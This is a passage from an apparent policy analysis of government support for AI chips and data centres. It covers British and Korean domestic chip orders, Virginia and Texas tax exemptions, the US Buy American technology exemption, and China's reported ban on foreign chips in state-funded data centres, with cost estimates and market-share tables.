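At that price, splitting the British money equally among three companies would buy about 2,100 chips from each, enough for each to recover about a fifth of its design cost. A single winner would sell about 6,400 chips and recover nearly two-thirds. Spreading the money protects the government if one design fails, but it leaves each company further from breaking even than a single winner would be. Korea's 25 servers would hold only 200 accelerators at eight per server. An order of that size can prove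 that a chip works, but it barely lowers the chip's unit cost.

Timing also matters, because an order placed after a company has finished its design can only help it recover the cost, while an earlier promise can affect whether it starts at all. Britain's commitment came early enough to do that in principle, but OLIX had already raised its $220 million, so it would probably have developed its chip anyway.

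Software is another fixed cost. Developers wrote most AI code for Nvidia's chips, so it runs on them without changes. Someone has to adapt and test each model on a new chip, however many customers use it. Korea has made this easier by choosing a narrow job, in which a few Korean models answer questions and summarise documents. Britain's research users run many different models and often change them, so a research supercomputer is one of the harder places to introduce a new chip. If British engineers do get common models running well, later customers will also benefit, which may be worth more to the companies than the revenue from the orders.

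Domestic orders also can't remove the dependence on foreign factories. Britain has no foundry that can make leading-edge chips. Korea has Samsung, which Rebellions uses, but FuriosaAI relies on Taiwan's TSMC. When foundries are full, a newcomer that wants a few thousand chips has little bargaining power compared with Nvidia. A company that gets its chips made must still test them in volume. At the National Assembly meeting, the head of HyperAccel, another Korean NPU designer, warned that supplying 10,000 units a month is very different from building a prototype.

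Domestic design still keeps more of the money at home. In the example, a foreign foundry and memory maker would take a third of the price ($10,000 of $30,000), compared with the 90% assumed for imported accelerators in the first section. On those assumptions, Britain would send about £49 million of its £146.8 million abroad instead of £132 million, if the chips perform as well as the imports they replace.

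A follow-up order large enough to cut unit costs would be harder to reserve. The WTO's procurement agreement lets a government skip open competition for a prototype or first product developed at its request, along with a limited number of units for field testing. The exemption does not cover quantity production meant to recover development costs. To reserve 10,000 chips for a domestic company, Britain or Korea would probably have to invoke the national security exception.

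## Data-centre tax breaks and the Buy American exemption for technology in the United States

South Korea and Britain spent public money to find first customers for home-designed chips. The United States has less need to, because American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google already design the accelerators that most other countries buy. Much of its public support for AI computing comes through tax breaks. Most states waive sales tax on data-centre equipment, and the federal government lets companies deduct the equipment's full cost at once. Neither normally depends on where a server comes from. Federal agencies can also buy foreign computers, because Congress has exempted commercial information technology from the Buy American Act since 2004.

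### What the tax breaks are worth

American states usually charge companies sales tax on the equipment they buy. Virginia waives it on computer equipment for data-centre operators that invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to SEJ's *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. Neither condition limits who supplies the equipment, and WTO rules would not allow a condition that required American servers.

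Federal full expensing, which Congress made permanent in 2025, lets a company deduct the entire cost of servers from its taxable profit in the first year, instead of in stages over the usual six tax years. The total deduction is the same, so the company gains only by paying its tax later. The deduction does not normally depend on where the equipment was made, but under one exception the president can order slower deductions for goods from countries that discriminate against American trade.

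The exemption waives $60 million in tax on $1 billion of servers in northern Virginia, where the sales tax is 6%. Of that, $43 million would have gone to the state, $7 million to regional transport and $10 million to local government. The company could have deducted that tax from its taxable profit, so at the 21% federal tax rate its net gain is about $47 million. In Texas, where the state rate is 6.25%, the exemption waives $62.5 million on the same purchase.

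Full expensing adds less. The usual deductions of 20%, 32%, 19.2%, 11.5%, 11.5% and 5.8% are worth 87.6% of an immediate one if the company's cost of capital is 8%. The gain is

0.21 × $1 billion × (1 − 0.876) = $26 million

Together the two breaks are worth about $73 million to the Virginia operator, or 7% of the price of the servers.

### What Virginia and Texas give up

Virginia has the largest data-centre market in the Western Hemisphere. Operators there bought $33.2 billion of tax-exempt equipment and software in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The state's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the previous year's total at $21.7 billion.

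Most reports put the exemption's cost for 2025 at $1.9 billion, but Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives $1.6 billion. The lower figure probably leaves out the 1% local portion of the sales tax, which would be $332 million on these purchases, about the size of the gap. Either way, the exemption cost more than half as much in 2025 as in the previous ten years combined. JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*, put that earlier total at $2.7 billion, or 53% of everything Virginia spent on economic incentives.

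Virginia's data-centre tax exemption has cost far more than the state planned for. When Virginia renewed it in 2016, the forecast cost for 2021 was $56.6 million, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption*. The institute, which opposes the tax break, says the 2025 cost was 900 times that forecast, but on its own figures the ratio is about 34. State staff now expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 and $1.35 billion in 2028, Virginia Business reports. Both figures are below the 2025 cost, so they look too low unless operators sharply cut their purchases.

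The Commonwealth Institute reports that 56 companies claimed the exemption in 2025, and that the legislature's auditors found five companies received 82% of the benefit.

Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year through its data-centre tax exemption. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, expect it to become the most expensive exemption of its kind in the country. As in Virginia, the cost has far exceeded the original projections. Williams (2026), in *Texas leaders question data center tax breaks*, reports that lawmakers are reconsidering the exemption.

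### How much investment the exemption attracted

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's audit body, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. This high estimate rests largely on evidence about how companies choose sites, because the exemption applies statewide and there are no similar Virginia counties without it for comparison. Operators also have an interest in saying the exemption was decisive.

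JLARC reviewed the exemption again in December 2024. According to extracts on the wiki page *Primary documents*, it estimated that the state recovered 48 cents in revenue per dollar of exemption, compared with 41 cents for the average Virginia incentive. It concluded that the exemption "does not pay for itself" if one counts only the state's share of costs and revenue.

Virginia loses sales tax only on equipment that operators would have bought there without the exemption. If JLARC's 90% is right, operators would have bought only a tenth of the equipment in Virginia anyway, so the real loss in 2025 was about $190 million of the $1.9 billion. If the right figure is 50%, the loss was $950 million.

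For the country as a whole, additionality must be much lower. Most competing states offer a similar exemption, so a large part of what Virginia gains is a loss for another state. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modelled a 100-megawatt American site over twelve years. They estimate its life-cycle value at roughly $10 billion and the effect of various changes as follows:

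| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay in opening | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | $172 million |
| Full expensing ends | $61 million |

If every state ended its incentives at once, an American site would lose about 3.4% of its value. That is close to the United Arab Emirates' modelled 3.5% advantage over the United States, so some projects might move abroad. But connecting sites to power a year sooner would more than offset that loss, at less cost to taxpayers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments against spending scarce money on such a lucrative industry. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, so its ranking of the factors is more useful than any single figure.

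### The fight over repeal

In February 2026 the Virginia Senate's finance committee voted to end the state's data-centre tax exemption on 1 January 2027, eight years early. The House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions, and the dispute nearly shut down the state government.

Supporters of the exemption argued that repealing it early would damage Virginia's reputation with business (Khalil, 2026, *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse*). This is a serious argument, because companies chose sites on the understanding that the exemption would last until 2035, but it applies much less to sites where construction hasn't started.

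Supporters can also point to the $1.3 billion in tax revenue that Loudoun County expects from data centres this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). Opponents reply that the exemption costs much more than data centres pay in property taxes. The amounts are hard to compare because Loudoun is only one county, and because property tax applies to all installed equipment while the exemption covers a single year's purchases.

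It is easier to follow one batch of servers. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4% of its assessed value and, roughly as Loudoun does, assesses servers at half their cost in the first year and ten percentage points less each year after that. Over five years it collects

4% × (50% + 40% + 30% + 20% + 10%) = 6% of the purchase price

That is $60 million on $1 billion of servers, the same as the sales tax waived. Before counting the cost of roads and public services, state and local governments together would then gain revenue overall if more than half of the servers were there because of the exemption. But most of the gain goes to the county, and the state bears most of the loss.

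Virginia lawmakers compromised in June by keeping the exemption and adding a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the first statewide tax of its kind. The tax raises up to $600 million a year and expires after two years. The campaign group Clean Virginia (2026) says this falls far short of a fair share.

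By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt site uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the new tax would cost it at most $78 million a year. The sales-tax exemption would save the site's owner $1.8 billion on $30 billion of hardware, or $360 million a year if the servers last five years. Even if the new tax were permanent, it would recover only about a fifth of that annual saving.

Other states have gone further. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reported in August that several were repealing or changing their exemptions, which could raise data-centre costs by 7% or more. That is at the high end, since a 6% sales tax adds just under 5% to the cost of a site if IT equipment makes up 80% of capital costs, the Bank of America estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. A 7% increase would need a tax rate of almost 9%.

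### Where the equipment comes from

American imports of goods from Taiwan rose from about $116 billion in 2024 to about $200 billion in 2025, mainly because of AI servers and accelerators. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn also assemble servers in Mexico for the American market.

These customs figures overstate how much of the spending goes to foreign companies, because they count Nvidia's share of each server's price as an import. On the Bernstein estimates in the first section, foundries, memory makers and their equipment suppliers take 9–12% of a data centre's cost, or about 13–18% of the hardware bill. If assemblers keep another 5%, foreign companies earn roughly $200 million on $1 billion of servers, or somewhat less because several big makers of chip-factory equipment are American. A European buyer of the same servers would send perhaps $900 million abroad.

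The tax breaks caused only part of that foreign revenue. If a tenth of the servers would not have been bought anywhere without them, the $60 million of waived sales tax adds about $20 million to foreign revenue, or 33 cents per public dollar. The similar estimate for the EU's Gigafactories was €1.18 per public euro.

Manufacturing experience does go abroad, because each order helps TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix improve their production. But these companies are from friendly countries, and TSMC and Samsung also have factories in the United States. China gains more from orders for electrical equipment. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that China makes many critical parts for them. Buyers wait more than two years on average for a transformer. China also supplied roughly 70% of the lithium-ion batteries that the United States imported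 in 2024. Federal energy tax credits limit Chinese content, which pushes some buyers towards other suppliers, but a data centre can buy Chinese batteries without claiming the credits. Backup power is only about 4% of a site's cost, so far less is spent on it than on chips.

Unlike the tax breaks, tariffs could discourage imports. But when President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips in January 2026, he exempted those imported for American data centres. On $1 billion of covered chips, that exemption is worth up to $250 million, about four times as much as Virginia's tax break. Without it, the federal government would be taxing purchases that states subsidise.

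### Who owns and rents the sites

Most of the benefit goes to American companies, above all the hyperscalers. But the state conditions on investment and jobs do not exclude foreign owners, and when a site has them, part of its tax saving goes abroad. Japan's NTT runs a large campus in northern Virginia. In October 2025 a group that included BlackRock, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which has sites in Virginia and Texas, for about $40 billion.

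Virginia also lets companies that rent space in a shared data centre claim the sales-tax exemption on their own servers. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has reportedly rented Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. The exemption may have lowered the price a Chinese developer pays to rent from an American cloud company, and renting gives the developer computing power that export controls stop it from buying at home.

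State limits on foreign-controlled companies mostly concern land. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 bars companies controlled from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia from buying property in the state or leasing it for a year or more, but it does not stop them from renting computing time.

The federal government tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the controls as covering certain foreign data-centre activities, so a Chinese company could apparently face tighter limits when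 renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia than in Virginia.

### The Buy American Act and its technology exemption

Congress passed the Buy American Act in 1933 to protect jobs during the Depression. It requires federal agencies to prefer American goods for use in the United States. A manufactured product counts as American if it is made there and domestic components make up enough of its total component cost. For decades that share had to exceed 50%, and the minimum will reach 75% by 2029.

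Agencies apply the Buy American Act mostly as a price preference. When the lowest domestic bid comes from a large company, a civilian agency adds 20% to the foreign price before comparing the two. If foreign equipment costs $100,000, the agency buys the domestic version at $119,000 but not at $121,000.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, exempts information technology that is a commercial product, including computers, from the Buy American restriction on foreign products. The exemption began as Section 535 of a spending bill for 2004, and Congress has renewed it in its annual spending laws since.

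The exemption followed a fight over a defence bill, in which Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had pushed for stricter Buy American rules. Nextgov's *Defense bill strips Buy American revisions* (2003) reported critics' warnings that computers assembled from many components would not qualify as American. Harris Miller, who led the industry's trade association, told Space War that the components were made in dozens of countries and that the factory locations changed regularly. An American computer maker could therefore have failed to meet the stricter rules without knowing it.

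When the agencies wrote the exemption into their rules, they said the aim was to promote the government's access to commercial technology (Federal Register, *Exception to the Buy American Act for Commercial Information Technology*, 2006). One respondent wanted the Defense Department left out of the exemption because foreign companies might gain access to its systems, but the agencies answered that Congress had made no such exception. Washington Technology's *Limits ease on foreign IT buys* (2004) reported that the bill containing the exemption also required agencies to list their purchases of foreign-made goods.

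The exemption changes less than it seems to. In Nextgov's *Broad spending bill exempts IT from Buy American* (2003), two procurement lawyers predicted that it would affect few contracts, because trade agreements already overrode the Buy American Act for most large purchases. The Federal Register notice likewise says the exemption mainly affects orders between the small-purchase limit and $193,000. Taiwan and Mexico have procurement agreements with the United States, so their servers count as domestic in large orders. China has none, and the trade-agreement rules generally keep Chinese-made computers out of those orders, with or without the exemption.

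### What Buy American rules cost per job

Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues (2024), in *The Increasing Cost of Buying American*, estimated the effects of the Buy American Act using federal contract records from 2001 onwards. In 2014, foreign suppliers won 2.8% of the government's spending on manufactured goods, while imports made up 27.6% of manufactured goods used in the whole economy. The study used the gap between the foreign shares of government and private purchases in each industry to measure how much harder it is to sell foreign goods to the government.

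Not all of the gap comes from the Act, since foreign companies may struggle with American paperwork anyway. To separate the two, Bombardini and colleagues looked at what the government buys for use in Europe, where the Act does not apply. In their most cautious version, about half of the gap remained even there, so they attributed only the other half to the Act. They put both versions into a model of trade between American regions and the rest of the world, and then removed or tightened the rules:

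| Rule | Manufacturing jobs created | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on foreign finished goods, full gap | About 100,000 | $132,100–137,700 |
| Limits on foreign finished goods, cautious version | Just over 50,000 | $111,500–132,300 |
| Raising the domestic component share from 50% to 75% | 41,300 | $154,000–237,800 |

The cost is the loss in Americans' economic welfare, expressed in dollars, not a payment from the treasury. Jobs from the component rule cost more partly because the industries it protects employ fewer workers per dollar of output. The results depend on the model, but in a separate test comparing local areas directly, the economists found that extra federal orders raised manufacturing employment by about as much as the model predicted.

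They also found little evidence that the rules favour industries where larger output lowers costs, which would be the main economic reason to use them as industrial policy. Shifting protection towards those industries would raise welfare by only $3.69 per person and eliminate 13,700 jobs.

In 2014, computers and electronics were the only industry in which the component rule was binding. The industry has a technology exemption, but the category also includes radar, navigation instruments and other military electronics that are not commercial products.

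Ending the exemption would therefore probably create few jobs, at a high cost per job. Large orders could still go to Taiwan and Mexico under the trade agreements. Since 2009, off-the-shelf products have only had to be made in a US factory to count as American. A server assembled in Texas from Taiwanese boards would qualify, so the change would move some final assembly to the United States but almost no chip production. Suppose it takes 300 workers to assemble $1 billion of servers a year and domestic assembly adds 5% to the price. The government would pay $50 million more a year, or about $167,000 per job.

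Federal purchases are also too small to change where the industry builds its servers. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Bombardini and colleagues put all federal purchases of manufactured goods, including aircraft, at roughly $130 billion a year.

### The coming ban on Chinese chips

From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain certain Chinese chips. Congress passed the ban in late 2022, naming the chip makers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (February 2026) proposes detailed rules. The technology exemption does not override the ban, which covers commercial products and even the smallest purchases, according to PolicyRisk's *Government to Block Shady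 Semiconductors in Defense Contracts*. Agencies get an extra year for commercial products that have no alternative.

The ban depends on who made the chip, not on where the server was assembled, so it avoids the main weakness of the Buy American test. It is also harder to check, because a contractor has to find out who made the memory and the minor controller chips in every product. PolicyRisk reports an official estimate of about $1.8 billion in costs to the public over ten years. In July 2026 the White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains* (2026) ordered the defence department to write rules that make its contractors trace critical supply chains back to raw materials, which should make some of this checking easier.

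The ban applies only to what the government buys. A private operator in Virginia could buy servers with Chinese memory and still claim the sales-tax exemption on them.

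## China's rules against foreign chips in state-funded data centres

China bars foreign chips from any new data centre that has taken state money, including those of private companies, so its rule reaches much further than the American ban on Chinese chips. The Chinese rule is the strictest origin rule that any government now applies to AI computing. Like China's earlier wind rule and battery list, it reserves part of the home market for Chinese producers. Their share of the Chinese market has grown a lot since the rule appeared, but American export controls were already holding back Nvidia's sales, so the rule's effect is hard to isolate.

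### What the rule says, and how anyone knows

According to a Reuters report of 5 November, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), regulators required new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel orders for them. Regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

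The 30% threshold probably forced few companies to remove servers. The building, power and cooling make up about 32% of a site's cost in Epoch AI's breakdown, and the servers go in last, so a project that had spent 30% of its budget would normally have had chips on order but few installed. Reuters learned of one private project in a north-western province, planned around Nvidia chips, that stopped before construction began.

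All of this comes from two unnamed sources, who did not say which agency had issued the guidance. It was also unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide. Tom's Hardware noted that the government had not published the directive. The trade-policy database Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the rule as in force since 5 November 2025, but qualifies the entry with "reportedly".

The rule followed several milder measures, and the evidence for most of them is also thin:

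| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Shanghai aims for domestic chips to make up over half of the computing chips in new AI data centres by 2025; Beijing's city government aims to be able to build such centres entirely with domestic technology by 2027 | Published city plans |
| August 2025 | Data centres must buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers | Press reports |
| August 2025 | Officials press companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20 | Press reports |
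| November 2025 | State-funded sites may use only Chinese chips | Press report |
| June 2026 | Draft plan for a national data-centre network using 80% Chinese technology | Press reports |

PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia* reported the 50% instruction. Fortune (2025) reported that officials pressed government-linked companies hardest in the campaign against the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to meet American export rules.

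The draft plan is the most ambitious of these measures, at a cost of about $295 billion over five years (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). Its 80% target looks looser than the complete ban of 2025, though the target may cover equipment other than chips. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubts that Chinese factories can make enough chips to meet the projected 2028 timeline.

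### Cheaper electricity for sites with Chinese chips

Local governments also pay data centres to choose Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used them. Tom's Hardware says the discount lowers the price to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and that cash grants are large enough to run a data centre for about a year. Trivium China (2025) quotes the Financial Times as saying technology companies had complained to regulators about the running costs of domestic chips.

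A 50% discount on electricity offsets the extra power bill for chips that use twice as much electricity for the same work. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* reports that Chinese chips use 30–50% more than Nvidia's H20, so the discounted bill would be 25–35% lower than for a site with H20s at the full price. Aigazine cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.5 times as much energy per unit of computing as Nvidia's better GB200 NVL72, so its bill would be 25% higher even at half price. But American rules already kept the GB200 out of China, so the H20 was the relevant comparison for most buyers.

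The electricity discount is a fairly weak incentive. A one-gigawatt site with H20s that uses 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the figure in Epoch AI's cost model, would pay about $780 million a year at 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Chinese chips that need 40% more electricity for the same work would cost about $550 million a year to run at half price. The saving of about $235 million is 4% of the yearly cost of the servers, if they cost $30 billion and last five years. The break-even premium, the most extra a buyer could pay for an equivalent Chinese chip and still recover it through the discount, is therefore only about 4%. It was about 11% in the EU's Gigafactories tender and 150% in Canada's Access Fund. The cash grants would raise the Chinese figure, but only for a year or so.

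The discount also looks like a clear breach of the WTO's subsidies agreement. The United States would be in an awkward position to complain, though, because it blocks sales of Nvidia's best chips to China.

### The Tianhe-2 supercomputer

China had already replaced American accelerators once, on a much smaller scale, in Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou. The machine used Intel processors and Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators when it became the fastest in the world in June 2013. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence for any American technology sold to the university that built it and to three national supercomputing centres. The bureau explained in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

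The university had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with newer Intel accelerators. Instead, it designed its own, the Matrix-2000 (Feldman, 2017, *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*). Each could do about 2.46 trillion calculations a second, more than twice as many as the Intel chip it replaced. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the ranking of the fastest supercomputers, told HPCwire (2017) that the university said a Chinese factory had made the chip but would not disclose the process. In a report on the upgrade, Dongarra wrote that the work took about two years and that the chip roughly matched Intel's latest accelerator.

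The upgraded machine kept 35,584 processors from the American company Intel. They provided about 8% of its peak speed, and the same number of Matrix-2000s provided the other 92%.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with chips designed entirely in China. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thinks the American ban made Chinese chip development more concerted but probably did not change TaihuLight's schedule, because its designers had already planned to use Chinese processors. Without the ban, Tianhe-2 would probably have received its Intel upgrade well before TaihuLight started up. The ban delayed that upgrade and led China to design a second chip of its own, adding to a state programme that was already succeeding.

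The present task is much larger. Huawei now takes about eleven days to ship as many accelerators as the upgraded Tianhe-2 contained. A supercomputing centre can also employ programmers to rewrite its software for an unusual chip, which few companies that rent AI computing can afford to do.

### How American controls and Chinese orders worked together

From October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China, and Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers. Each time the rules tightened, Chinese chip makers gained customers who had no better choice. *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* argues that the controls spurred investment in China's chip industry instead of holding the industry back.

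But a chip maker planning a factory order two years ahead can't rely on a restriction that Washington may lift at any time. State orders solve that problem, because they last as long as Beijing wants them to. The controls also made the orders easier for Beijing to impose. Forcing Chinese developers to give up Nvidia's newest chips would have met strong resistance at home, but losing the H20 hurt them much less.

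Washington relaxed its policy by licensing sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. By May 2026 it had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Chinese companies need their own government's approval even for the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026).

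The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that the first H200s reached China in the quarter that ended on 26 July and brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. At $30,000 each, that would be fewer than 30,000 chips. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre accelerators in China for the following quarter, and did so again in November, when it forecast total revenue of $130 billion (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026). By 2026, Beijing's policy probably limited sales of H200-class chips more than Washington's did, though the American ban was still the first barrier to sales of anything faster.

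### Who sells accelerators in China now

The best figures come from the research firm IDC. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* gives its numbers for 2025, and 凤凰网科技's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) those for the first half of 2026:

| | All of 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
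| All Chinese makers | 1.65 million (41%) | At least 47% |

The 47% is the combined share of the five Chinese companies for which IDC's coverage gives figures. Huawei is far ahead of Alibaba's chip unit T-Head (7%), Cambricon (5%), Baidu's Kunlunxin (4%) and Hygon (3%). Smaller Chinese makers share the remaining 19% with AMD and others, so the total Chinese share could be as high as about two-thirds.

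Nvidia's position in China is less clear than the table suggests. The company put its share of the Chinese market at zero in late 2025, and its accounts show almost no data-centre sales there in 2026, yet IDC counts 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in six months. IDC does not say which products these were, and they may include old stock, chips that reached China through other countries, or cards that Nvidia sells for other purposes. If many came through other countries, Nvidia still earned the money, and the origin rules did less to keep spending in China than Nvidia's official sales there imply.

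Huawei does not publish separate results for its accelerators. Its listed rivals have grown quickly:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | January–September | 14.96 | 58% | 2.85 |
| Cambricon | January–September | 9.53 | 107% | 3.71 |
| MetaX (forecast) | January–September | 2.5–3.1 | 106–151% | 0.59–0.72 |
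| Moore Threads | January–June | 1.74 | 147% | Small loss |

The Hygon and MetaX figures are from 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026), and the Moore Threads figures are from Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Hygon also sells general-purpose processors, so part of its revenue is largely unrelated to AI.

Cambricon's quarterly report, 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), lists government grants of only 123 million yuan for the nine months, about 1% of revenue. Most of the state's help to the company must therefore come through its customers. Cambricon has also taken on considerable risk. 郑's *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (2026) reports inventory of 11.7 billion yuan, more than the company's revenue for the nine months, and negative operating cash flow in the third quarter. Cambricon aims for at least 100 billion yuan in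 revenue over 2026–28. If the fourth quarter matches the third, it will need about 43 billion yuan in each of the next two years, more than three times its 2026 revenue.

Chinese chipmakers remain small by world standards. Cambricon had record revenue of $530 million in the third quarter, while Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 200 times as much. In April, DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, but would have only about 13% of the world market.

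The growth should lower Chinese makers' costs, though. If they had built as many high-end accelerators before 2025 as in 2025, their 2026 output would more than double their lifetime total. Under the rule of thumb that unit costs fall 20% with each doubling of total output, costs would drop by about 22%. No domestic order in Europe, Canada or South Korea comes close to that scale.

Some of the new capacity may go unused. In early 2025, before the rule, Chinese press reported that up to 80% of newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Construction has continued, and *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties competing for data centres amid worries about overbuilding. An origin rule makes this problem worse for the chip makers' customers, but the chip makers are paid whether or not anyone uses the servers.

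### How much the rule itself changed

Nvidia's official sales in China collapsed before the rule appeared, mostly because of American licensing and informal pressure from Beijing. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4* reports that the H20 brought in only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

Most of Huawei's growth also came before the rule could have had much effect. It shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025, which leaves at most about 510,000 for the second half, and 572,000 in the six months after that. Shipments therefore rose by roughly 200,000 in a half-year that was two-thirds over when Reuters reported the guidance, and by only about 60,000 in the next. Nvidia's shipments, by contrast, fell over the same three half-years, from about 1.2 million to 1.0 million and then 678,000, according to IDC. The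 sharper fall came after the rule, but Beijing was also holding back import approvals in those months.

Limited manufacturing capacity in China may have reduced the rule's effect on chip output. Reuters noted that SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, faced supply constraints because American sanctions had cut it off from advanced equipment. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, reserving state-funded data centres for domestic chips only changes which customers get them. The rule would then raise output later, by making it less risky for chip makers to expand. Cambricon's large inventory fits this explanation, since 中国证券报 interprets it as the company securing supplies ahead of deliveries, but it could also reflect slower sales.

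Demand was growing for other reasons too. Cambricon attributes its results to winning more business and helping customers put AI to use, and Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) credits both the AI boom and demand for Chinese chips. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) credits both geopolitics and self-reliance. Comparing state-funded and private sites before and after November 2025 would separate the rule's effect from these other causes, but nobody outside the government can do this while the rule's text and the list of affected projects remain secret.

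### What it cost Chinese users

China has had fewer accelerators than it would otherwise have bought. Judging by IDC's numbers, it got about 2 million in the first half of 2026, the same pace as in 2025, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue outside China roughly doubled. American controls explain much of this shortfall, but Beijing itself chose not to approve H200s in quantity. Reuters warned in 2025 that the rule against foreign chips in state-funded data centres could widen China's gap with the United States in computing power.

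Software also makes it harder to move to Chinese chips. Reuters found that developers used to Nvidia's reliable software were reluctant to switch even to Chinese chips that rivalled some of Nvidia's on performance. Training a model on new chips is much harder than running a finished one, because training can require thousands of chips to work together for weeks. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training, while using Huawei's to run the model.

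Other developers went abroad. The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Money that Beijing hoped to keep for Huawei goes instead to foreign data centre operators and Nvidia, so a strict rule at home can increase leakage through another channel. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access may close much of this route, which would again send customers to Chinese chip makers.

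### Foreign parts inside Chinese chips

A Huawei accelerator counts as Chinese under the rule, but much of its value may come from outside China. In October 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to identify their components, reported that samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C contained dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC in Taiwan. The samples' fast memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

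Huawei had obtained TSMC dies for its 910C accelerator, despite American sanctions, through an intermediary that placed the orders. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that there were more than two million. Each 910C uses two, so the stock would be enough for about a million accelerators, before losses in assembly. Huawei shipped about 1.4 million accelerators of all types between January 2025 and June 2026. SMIC also makes dies for Huawei, and nobody has published how many came from each company, but Taiwanese silicon could account for a large part of what IDC counts as Chinese sales.

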